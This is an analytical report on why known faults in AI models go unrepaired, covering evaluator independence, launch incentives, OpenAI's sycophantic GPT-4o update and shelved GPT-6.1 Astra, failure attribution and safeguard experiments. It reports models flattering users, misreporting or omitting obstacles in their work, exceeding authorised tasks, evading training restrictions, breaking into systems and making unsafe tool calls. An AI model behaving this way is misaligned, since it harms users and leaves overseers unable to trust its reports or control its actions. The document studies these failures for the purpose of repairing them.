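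A company's engineers can still repair a problem when the finding is redacted, because they can read the full version. But the redaction makes it harder for other people to ask about the repair or retest the model, so they depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may find it harder to learn what happened to their findings, whichever account of the dismissals is right.

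### Testing without the power to block

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, goes much further in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community*. The adviser argues that outside evaluations are harmful and that funders should stop expanding them. On this view, tests for dangerous capabilities reduce risk only if somebody can stop a dangerous model, and METR, Apollo and UK AISI cannot. As far as the adviser knows, no outside evaluation has ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model before release. The adviser also argues that the evaluations give developers free testing and good publicity.

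The adviser also objects that evaluations reverse the burden of proof. In the adviser's view, developers should have to show that their research will not kill everyone, but now they can carry on until somebody else demonstrates a danger. The adviser adds that evaluators depend on developers for access, share their social circles and often move between the same jobs. Unnamed insiders reportedly said they could not criticise the companies publicly without losing access. The post recommends ControlAI as a better use of donors' money, so its author has an interest too.

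Developers may benefit even from alarming results. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used somewhat frightening findings about their models' capabilities to their own advantage, for example through what they feature in system cards. This makes evaluators look like collaborators. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, writes that third-party assessments can confirm safety claims and help build confidence in them. That helps companies sell their products, though it is also valuable to the public if the claims are true.

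Defenders of evaluations reply that evidence and expertise have to exist before anyone can act on them. One commenter on the post argued that a law restricting AI companies needs a means of enforcement, and that if competent testers already exist, legislators only have to require companies to cooperate with them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* similarly presents its evaluations partly as pilots of arrangements for third-party testing.

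Another reply is that evaluators should stay neutral. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent verifiers should check systems against established requirements, not decide which risks warrant intervention by regulators. Otherwise people could suspect them of pursuing an ideology. A tester who had publicly called for a model's cancellation might also read an ambiguous result as a sign of danger, and the developer would have an excuse to dismiss the finding.

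This is a reasonable case against giving every testing group a veto, but an evaluator can also have enforcement powers. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, both audits organisations and fines them. Birhane and colleagues record a £12.7 million penalty against TikTok for misusing children's data. Evaluators can also stay neutral while reporting on repairs. They can ask what the developer has changed, test the model again and publish the result without taking a view on whether the company should have released it.

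In its account of its role, UK AISI considers the science too immature for evaluators to certify that a system is safe. It does include repair among its purposes. It wants to be a "constructive partner" whose feedback on specific attacks helps developers strengthen their safeguards, and it calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities and safeguards over time. But developers decide whether to change anything. UK AISI sees a significant role for governments in setting thresholds that would trigger action, though it had only begun to work on them when it wrote the account.

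Developers could help resolve some of this dispute by publishing what they know, such as whether an outside finding has ever delayed a launch. The 25 responses documented in the Belfer Center study are evidence that evaluations change something, though those responses may have come after release. The adviser's narrower claim, that evaluations have not forced companies to do anything, fits the record much better because nearly all of the responses were voluntary.

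Evaluators can criticise developers, as METR's review in May shows, but METR and Redwood's own account supports the claim that dependence on access softens what evaluators write. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by comparing drafts with published reports, or by checking whether evaluators who publish harsh findings get invited back. Evaluators that follow AEF-1 already disclose their conditions and conflicts of interest, which would supply some of the data.

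The adviser thinks evaluations diverted money and attention from regulation. Another commenter credits evaluators with helping to pass laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Both may be right, and evidence probably can't show whether evaluations have helped or hindered regulation, because nobody can observe how the past few years would have gone without METR.

Who should bear the burden of proof depends mainly on how much risk people should tolerate while the facts are unclear. The same commenter pointed out that US drug makers did not have to prove their products were both safe and effective until 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public outcry over a disaster. That history shows how the burden can shift, but not where it belongs for AI. UK AISI's view that nobody can yet certify a model as safe stops no releases under the present arrangement, but it would be enough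 to stop every frontier release if developers had to prove safety first.

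## Why do developers leave known problems in place?

As long as developers don't have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, they decide which known problems to fix first and which to leave. Whether a problem gets fixed depends on who hears about it, whether that person can delay a launch, and what the developer would lose by delaying.

### Who can stop a launch?

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT's models in spring 2025. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding. In what the company called "vibe checks", experienced employees chatted with the new model and judged whether it behaved well. Safety evaluations checked for serious harms. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company looked at their ratings and usage.

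Only some of these results could stop a launch. The safety tests that could do so mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested whether models invented facts or deceived people, but it used those results more to track overall progress than to decide on launches. An employee could therefore cite a rule if an update helped criminals, but had to persuade whoever was in charge of the launch if it misled honest users.

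The way OpenAI built its updates could also leave no one responsible for a fault. The company often tested many small changes separately and then combined them in one model. If five changes each look harmless but together make the model worse, each developer can truthfully say that their own change passed.

Some findings arrive much earlier, while developers can still change the training. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that it watches for signs of misbehaviour during reinforcement learning and uses them when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause the training.

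### What does a delay cost?

Suppose a new model would earn a company $3 million a day more than the old one, and repairing a fault in it would take 20 days. Waiting for the repair would cost the company $60 million. Launching without it would do $200 million of damage to users, so waiting would be much better overall. But if the company bore only 10% of that damage, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, launching would cost it $20 million, a third of the cost of waiting. Waiting would be cheaper for the company only if it bore more than 30% of the damage.

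These figures are invented, but any company that bears the whole cost of a delay and only part of the harm has a reason to launch too early. That reason is stronger when managers are unsure the fault is real. If they put the chance at 50%, the expected cost of launching falls to $10 million, while waiting still costs $60 million.

Competition gives developers more reason to avoid delaying a release for repairs. In November 2026, OpenAI advertised that its GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A lead like that may disappear with a competitor's next release, so a company that delays its own release by a month to repair a fault may have much less to advertise.

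Waiting can also hurt users, because a new model may have one new fault but lack several old ones. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to follow explicit safety restrictions. Every week of delay kept customers on the older model, which followed those restrictions less often. Releasing a model with known problems can therefore be the safer choice, if the company has compared the old faults with the new ones.

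Developers find it harder to delay a release over a problem that a model they have already launched also has. They often compare a new model with its predecessor, so an old fault becomes part of the standard. Suppose a model misreports its own work in 2% of tasks, and the company accepts any successor whose rate is at most a tenth higher than the previous model's. After five releases the rate could reach 2% × 1.1⁵ ≈ 3.2%, although nobody approved a rise of more than 0.3 percentage points at any one release. A fixed limit of 2.5% would have stopped the third release.

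### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Among other changes, it added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. But people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

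Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI went with these results over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

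The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then tested whether users approved of it. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both the training and the test, so the good ratings could not show that the testers were wrong.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night it mitigated much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because the old model was still available, OpenAI could protect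 users without repairing the new one.

OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. Their warning may have been hard to interpret at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. If testers had felt uneasy about all of them and most had turned out fine, unease alone would have been a poor reason to cancel a launch. OpenAI gave no figures on how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Before deciding whether to launch, the company could have spent a few days finding out what the testers had noticed, for example by giving the old and new models the same bad ideas from users and comparing how often each one agreed.

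Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as formal reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a rough measure or a tester's judgement. It began adding tests for sycophancy to the release process and planned to let volunteers test some updates early. It also promised to announce subtle updates and their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether these announcements appear, but they can't easily check whether a tester's doubts have stopped a later update, because a company has little reason to publicise the launches it blocks.

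### Keeping inspections apart from the work

Organisation theory offers a less charitable explanation for cases like this. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because other people expect them to, and that meeting these expectations brings legitimacy and resources. If the procedures get in the way of daily work, the organisation can keep them without letting them affect that work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. An AI company that did this might employ a capable evaluation team and publish its results, while its managers planned releases without considering them.

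The accounting scholar Michael Power applied similar ideas to inspection in *The Audit Society* (1997), about the spread of auditing in Britain. He argued that auditors had come to examine organisations' systems of control more than the work itself, so an organisation could satisfy them by having the right committees and documents. He also described the opposite problem, in which people reshape their work around whatever the auditors measure. An AI company could make that mistake by training its models to pass a well-known safety test.

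Decoupling can happen without bad faith. Evaluators may believe their work matters, and managers may agree with them and still read the results too late. Decoupling is therefore hard to tell from an ordinary shortage of staff and time, since both leave a long list of unrepaired problems. Internal company records could help distinguish them.

| Evidence | Shortage of staff and time | Decoupling |
| --- | --- | --- |
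| Problems still open after a year | Mostly minor or expensive to fix | Some are serious and cheap to fix |
| Effect of hiring more engineers | The list gets shorter | The company publishes more tests, and the list stays as long |
| Timing of test results | They reach the managers before the launch decision, if only just | They arrive after the decision, or go to people with no say in it |
| What gets a problem to the top of the list | Severity | Press coverage |

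The GPT-4o case fits both explanations. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance wasn't connected to its release process, as decoupling would predict. The company started to connect them within days of the failure, so it evidently could have done so earlier. But every company has useful research it hasn't yet used, and one failure doesn't establish a pattern.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared promises with published practice at a larger scale. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight commitments to the US government, including red teaming, rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, and public reporting of safety tests. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored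 highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

As with the Belfer Center's count, a low score may only mean that a company published little, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and some of those 11 largely did not develop models.

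The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, large companies that can afford staff to carry out commitments and write about them. A shortage of staff at the other companies would explain this at least as well as decoupling. The study gives stronger evidence that the promises were hard to check. The White House set up no way to monitor them and often worded them vaguely, so a company could sign and change nothing without anybody being able to prove it.

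### Deciding before the results come in

A company chooses the thresholds in its safety framework in advance, so part of the decision is made before launch week. When a result crosses a threshold, employees who want to delay can point to a rule, and those who want to go ahead have to argue for an exception. The testers who had doubts about GPT-4o were in the opposite position, because they had to argue for a delay.

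OpenAI's framework has a Critical level for models with dangerous cybersecurity skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted before it was sure, which is sensible when the tests take weeks and a mistake could be serious.

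Further tests led OpenAI to give Astra a Critical rating, the company's first for any model, which it announced on 1 September. While attacking recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

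The rating affected what customers could buy. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to others who defend computer systems. It also trained the model to refuse more requests. In a test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. But the threshold did not cause all of the delay. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and it held back a larger training run until 28 August. The limits on access are clearer evidence that the threshold worked, since OpenAI tied them to Astra's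 cyber capabilities. They were also comparatively easy for OpenAI to accept, because it could still sell Astra for everything else.

A company that sets a threshold still has to judge whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many", and whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough for release. In 2025, several developers published test results that did not support their conclusions. OpenAI's o3 model equalled or clearly beat human experts on three of four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and did so well on the fourth that the test was becoming too easy. OpenAI concluded that the model was still below its threshold for high risk, but did not explain what result would have put it above.

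The way a company scores a test can matter as much as the threshold. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for one of its models on a test of AI research skills. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. If the threshold had been 0.5, the scoring method would have determined whether the model crossed it. A threshold binds a developer only if it specifies the test, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use, as well as the score.

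A company can also change what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company could not provide adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

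This argument has some merit, because if several companies are about equally advanced, a pause by one of them mostly changes who is ahead. But Anthropic also had competitors when it made the pledge, and competition is the main pressure that a threshold has to withstand. A pledge to pause only with a comfortable lead applies when pausing would least harm the company's competitive position. Still, Anthropic changed its policy openly, which is better than keeping a written promise it no longer intended to honour, because governments and customers who had relied on the pledge could find out that it was gone.

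### The model that OpenAI shelved

Later that year, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because of how it behaved. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. It had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

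One of the new model's improvements may also have contributed to the problem. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to ease off when a task became difficult. Persistence is useful when the obstacle is a bug in a program, but an agent that lacks permission should stop and ask. Engineers who reward a model for finishing hard tasks also have to teach it this difference.

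Several things had changed since the GPT-4o launch. Testers could show that GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse on particular measures, which is harder to dismiss than a feeling that something is slightly off. OpenAI had also promised to let deception and unreliability block a launch, and Jain's reference to a bar suggests that it kept this promise, although the company has not publicly connected the two cases. The delay was probably also easier to accept because customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier that month.

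OpenAI was also under much more scrutiny. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened two months earlier, and on 20 September another OpenAI model had got around restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. If the company had then released an agent that it knew exceeded its authority, it would have had trouble defending itself after the next accident. Outsiders cannot tell how much this affected the decision not to launch. If it was the main reason, OpenAI might have launched the agent despite the same test results had it been under less scrutiny.

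OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale even though outsiders had found a related problem in it. Mint reports that UK AISI found the model more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. OpenAI's own tests had found it better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results may be correct, since the tests differed, and OpenAI sells the model with additional safeguards. But withdrawing a product that people already use is harder than cancelling one before launch, so a finding is most likely to change the decision if it arrives before then.

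OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after announcing the cancellation. According to the safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

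That is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have repaired most of the problem and accepted what was left, or it may have lowered its standard for release. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't settle which, because it doesn't show how much the new model improved on GPT-6.1 Astra. To find out, outsiders would need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores and the scores that OpenAI required for release.

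## Why is a known fault in a model hard to repair?

A developer who decides to repair a fault in a model may still not know how. When an ordinary program deletes the wrong folder, some line of its code caused the deletion. A programmer can look for that line, change it and run the program again with the same input, though the search may take weeks and the change may break something else.

When GPT-5.6 deleted people's personal folders after redefining the HOME variable, it was running commands it had composed itself, not instructions an engineer had written. Its tendency to make that mistake lay in its weights, the numbers that training had adjusted together. Engineers can read all of these numbers without knowing which to change so that the model handles the variable properly and otherwise behaves as before. The same request may also go well 99 times and badly once, so an engineer who tries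 it and sees no deletion has learned very little about whether the fault remains.

Ordinary programs often stop with an error message at the point where they fail. An agent can instead fail silently and continue to a wrong or unsafe result, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. If it misreads a file, the first visible sign may be a bad report an hour later.

### What can a developer change?

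Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes folders that the user told it to keep. Its developer has five main options.

| Change | What the developer would do | Main cost | What it leaves untouched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Tell the agent in its system prompt never to delete anything outside the project folder | A few hours' work and a longer prompt in every session | The model's tendency to make the mistake, including when it overlooks the instruction |
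| Output filter | Have another program check what the agent writes and block dangerous commands | Delays, extra computing and some blocked commands that were harmless | The model, and any dangerous command the filter doesn't recognise |
| Limits on tools | Withdraw permission to delete files outside the project folder | Legitimate jobs that the agent can no longer do | The model, and mistakes inside the project folder |
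| Further training | Give the finished model practice tasks and reward it for preserving files | Computing time, and new tests of everything else the model does | Situations that differ too much from the practice tasks |
| New training data | Add examples of careful file handling before training the next model | A long wait | Every model already in use |

Instructions, filters and tool limits only mitigate a fault, but they can still be the right choice. OpenAI's change to the system prompt reduced GPT-4o's flattery within hours, and an agent without permission to delete a file can't delete it, however badly it misunderstands the task. Even tool limits need care, because one that checked only where a folder appeared to be would have let Claude Code follow the 614 junctions to the programmer's live files.

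Training can address the cause of a fault, but it adjusts weights that the model also uses for other things. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, warn that mitigating one failure can worsen another. They cite research on consistency training, which teaches a model to respond similarly to different versions of a request but can also entrench its existing bad tendencies. A developer therefore has to repeat its other tests after training away a single fault.

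The best option also depends on why the agent deleted the folder. It may have misunderstood a junction, forgotten an instruction or received a wrong path from another agent. Better training data on junctions would not prevent a deletion caused by a wrong path.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step caused a run to fail. It is hardest when several agents work together, for instance when one plans, another searches the web and a third does the calculations. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the "decisive error", a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contained several, they chose the earliest.

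In one run, a system of agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. An agent retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16, another agent made the decisive error by overlooking the film *Demon Slayer* when it compared the lists. The wrong answer appeared only at step 19, when the system reported five shared films instead of six.

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 such failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and people built the other, Magentic-One. Three experts read the logs and marked the decisive errors, which took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers, and the three settled these cases by discussion.

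The researchers then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o, which either read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. Random guesses would have found the agent in about 21% of cases and the step in about 12%, so GPT-4o was barely better than chance at finding the exact step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for the step fell almost to zero.

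The methods were more useful for finding patterns. On the hand-built system, all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A developer with time to improve only one agent could use that result even if many of the individual diagnoses were wrong.

Attribution had improved a lot by October 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. Across all of Who&When, this method identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%. The same model, GLM-5.2, identified only 17.9% of the steps when it read each whole log at once, so most of the gain came from the method.

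Newer models also do better without such help. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on part of the same dataset. The best score for finding the exact step was 52% on the short, algorithm-generated logs (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39% on the longer logs from the hand-built system (Claude Opus 4.8). The 39% figure is rough. Scores on the longer logs differ by multiples of 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that there were only 28 of those logs.

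Some wrong answers are close to the right one. DeFA came within three steps of the error in 71.7% of cases, and *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 often named a later step in the same chain of events. An engineer might work back from that step to the cause, but one who trusted the answer would change the wrong thing, such as how the agent reports a count instead of how it compares two lists.

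Scores are much higher on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, but they are less informative. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's makers took successful runs, inserted an error and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed, so there is little doubt about the cause of each failure. DeFA found the exact step containing the error in 80.3% of a sample of these runs, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls the task nearly saturated for runs with a single agent.

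However, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the inserted errors can leave traces. In 311 runs of a text-game agent, a simple word-based classifier found every faulty step by reading each step on its own. Three general-purpose models found only 56% to 59% of them. Models trained on these runs reached at least 99.7%, but had learned to rely on the agent's recorded reasoning stopping after the error. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. DeFA's 52.7% on failures that arose naturally is therefore a better guide to what a developer could expect than its 80.3% on inserted ones.

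Once somebody has found the step where a run went wrong, the run is often easy to rescue. *CausalFlow* (2026) reports that changing one or a few steps often turned a failure into a success, and concludes that many agent failures are localised. But finding the step doesn't show a developer what to change in the model, as finding a faulty line of code usually would in a program. If a developer knows that the agent overlooked a film at step 16, it can rerun the task from there or tell the agent to check its lists twice. The developer still doesn't know why the model overlooks entries in tables, or what training would stop it.

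Diagnoses can still improve later work by improving the instructions a model receives, without changing the model itself. Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that turns lessons from past runs into written guidance for an agent. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the same system without these diagnoses.

### Retrying, rewriting and blocking

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested whether it is better to improve a bad answer than to throw it away, as a filter normally does. They gave 1,200 prompts on subjects such as health care, law and programming to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions: fairness, safety, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and user impact. Of the 4,276 usable answers, 426 (10.0%) scored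 below the threshold of 7.

All 426 then went through three treatments, with up to three attempts in each. A language model also rated the results from 1 to 5 for usefulness. The original answers had averaged 4.70.

| Treatment | Above the threshold, all eight dimensions | Above the threshold, five "fixable" dimensions | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same model tries again without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
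| The same model revises its answer with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| A second model, tuned for safety, rewrites the answer with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The second model got nearly every answer past the threshold but made the answers 22.3% less useful. This is a familiar problem with cautious rewriting, because graders find less to object to in an answer that commits to less.

Self-repair kept the answers useful, but the feedback accounts for only part of the 86.6%, because simply trying again reached 79.8% on the same five dimensions. Answers that the researchers selected for their low scores will often do better on a second attempt, partly because the first was unlucky. The average final scores were practically the same, at 6.72 after retrying and 6.71 after self-repair. Self-repair also failed to raise 169 answers above the threshold, and 21 of those got worse.

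Verma and colleagues call the other three dimensions (transparency, accountability and inclusivity) structural, because between 82.5% and 93.0% of answers failed them. They argue that current models lack the means to cite sources or leave an audit trail, so rewriting can't help much. The grader may instead have been too strict. A short answer to an everyday question may not need sources or several perspectives, and we may learn little about any one answer from a standard that nine in ten fail.

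The three researchers work for Responsible AI Labs, which makes the open-source software RAIL Guard, so they have an interest in its success. Software graded all the answers, using language models, simpler classifiers and rules. GPT-5.2 judged usefulness and was also one of the models tested. The second model rewrote its answers using feedback from the same evaluation system that then scored them, so it may have learned more about what scores well than about what helps a reader. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader may be biased and call for a comparison with human experts.

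The experiment with agents gives stronger evidence, because three annotators had agreed in advance which tool calls were unsafe. The four models each went through 400 scenarios, which made 1,600 runs for each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Unsafe tool calls |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10.6% |
| Check the agent's text before letting it use a tool | 8.1% |
| Check each proposed tool call | 7.7% |
| Check each proposed call and let the agent revise its plan | 7.1% |

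The strongest safeguard prevented a third of the unsafe calls, but about 114 of the 1,600 runs still ended in an unsafe call. The extra benefit of letting the agent revise its plan could easily be due to chance. The share of tasks the agents completed hardly changed, though the paper reports it as 70% to 71% in the text and 34% to 38% in a chart caption.

The results also varied widely between models. Checking the text cut Claude's unsafe calls from 8.0% to 2.4%, because Claude usually didn't act when it had refused in writing. The same check cut GPT-5.3's rate only from 16.8% to 14.0%. GPT-5.3 had produced fewer failing answers than GPT-5.2 in the first experiment, but made about twice as many unsafe tool calls. A developer that replaces its model therefore can't assume the old filter will work as well on the new one. In system administration, where mistakes can be especially damaging, even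 the strongest safeguard reduced the share of runs with an unsafe call only from 21.5% to 16.5%.

### Why does a model repeat an error it can describe?

Recent experiments with agents show that a model's explanation of its own failure can do surprisingly little to help it avoid the same mistake next time, whereas a person who can explain a mistake has usually gone some way towards avoiding it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 paper by Huang, Chen and colleagues, took a similarly pessimistic view, and the problem remains even though models have improved enormously since then.

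In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the Qwen3.7-max model 261 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and banking. It failed 123 of them and got up to three more attempts at each. When it retried without writing a critique, it completed 53 (43.1%). When it wrote a critique of its failed run and read it before retrying, it completed 55 (44.7%), a gain of two tasks that is no better than luck. In banking, the hardest area, it completed 22 of 83 either way.

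Sometimes the description of the fault is wrong. In one banking task, the agent had to deposit a $25 cheque before closing a customer's account. It left out the amount, so the deposit failed and it could not close the account. The agent attributed the failure to the account information and made the same faulty call again. Such misdiagnoses are easy to make because the cause often occurs well before the visible failure. In the banking runs that failed through a wrong or missing action, the first such error came a median of four required steps before the end.

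A good diagnosis can also lose its influence as the agent works. Zhao and colleagues inserted a diagnosis, written by another system, at the start of 173 new attempts and recorded when the agent first went against it. At first 99% of the runs followed the diagnosis, but only 71% had followed it without a lapse by the fifth tool call, and fewer than half by the thirteenth. This measure is strict, because a run that lapses once is counted as noncompliant from then on. But the decline is consistent with the diagnosis being only a few sentences among a growing number of instructions, tool results and earlier messages that the language model has to process.

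Explaining an error is also easier than avoiding it. A model explaining why a deposit failed can read a log that already shows the consequences of leaving out the amount, but to avoid the failure it has to include the amount before anything has gone wrong. And the explanation does not change the model's weights, so in the next session the model is just as likely to leave out the amount, unless the software saves the explanation and shows it to the model.

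Even within a single response, information inside a model may not affect its answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to find the faulty step in a log. With a small Qwen model on the shorter logs, the probe was right 47.6% of the time, compared with at most 14.3% for the model's own answers. The probe may have picked up surface clues like those that Xu and Gao found, so this doesn't prove that the model had worked out the mistake. But when the researchers strengthened the link between the parts of the model that attended to the faulty step and the parts that wrote the answer, the model's accuracy rose to 30.2%, so at least some of the information was usable.

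Zhao and colleagues' remedy is software that diagnoses the failure from outside the agent, records what the agent has already fixed and reminds it when it drifts. With this software the agent completed 85 of the 123 tasks (69.1%). Without the reminders it completed 74, which supports the idea that agents lose track of a diagnosis, although the gain was statistically significant only in banking. The method also depends on knowing that the first attempt failed and being able to try again, which is not possible when a user's personal folder is already gone.

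### What happens when a fault has good tests?

Training has produced much better results, at least for faults that researchers know how to measure. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and vulnerability to certain jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to give forbidden help. In August, in a project at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and obedience to instructions hidden in documents, and their automated researchers mitigated all ten.

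For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a way of training a small open model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one processor and submitted it for testing. Then they read each other's results and tried again. They could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. In almost all of their methods, they built training examples from the small model's own answers and simple rules.

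Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that improved from 60% to 90% would have closed 75% of its gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean. If a method closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average would be 63%, but the geometric mean would be only 43%. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall, so the agents couldn't succeed by neglecting the difficult tests. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's math skills, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

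Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, so "mitigated all ten" includes at least one failure with about three quarters of the gap left. Sycophancy, which caused OpenAI a lot of trouble in 2025, was one of the harder ones. In two single runs done for comparison with simpler versions of the system, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

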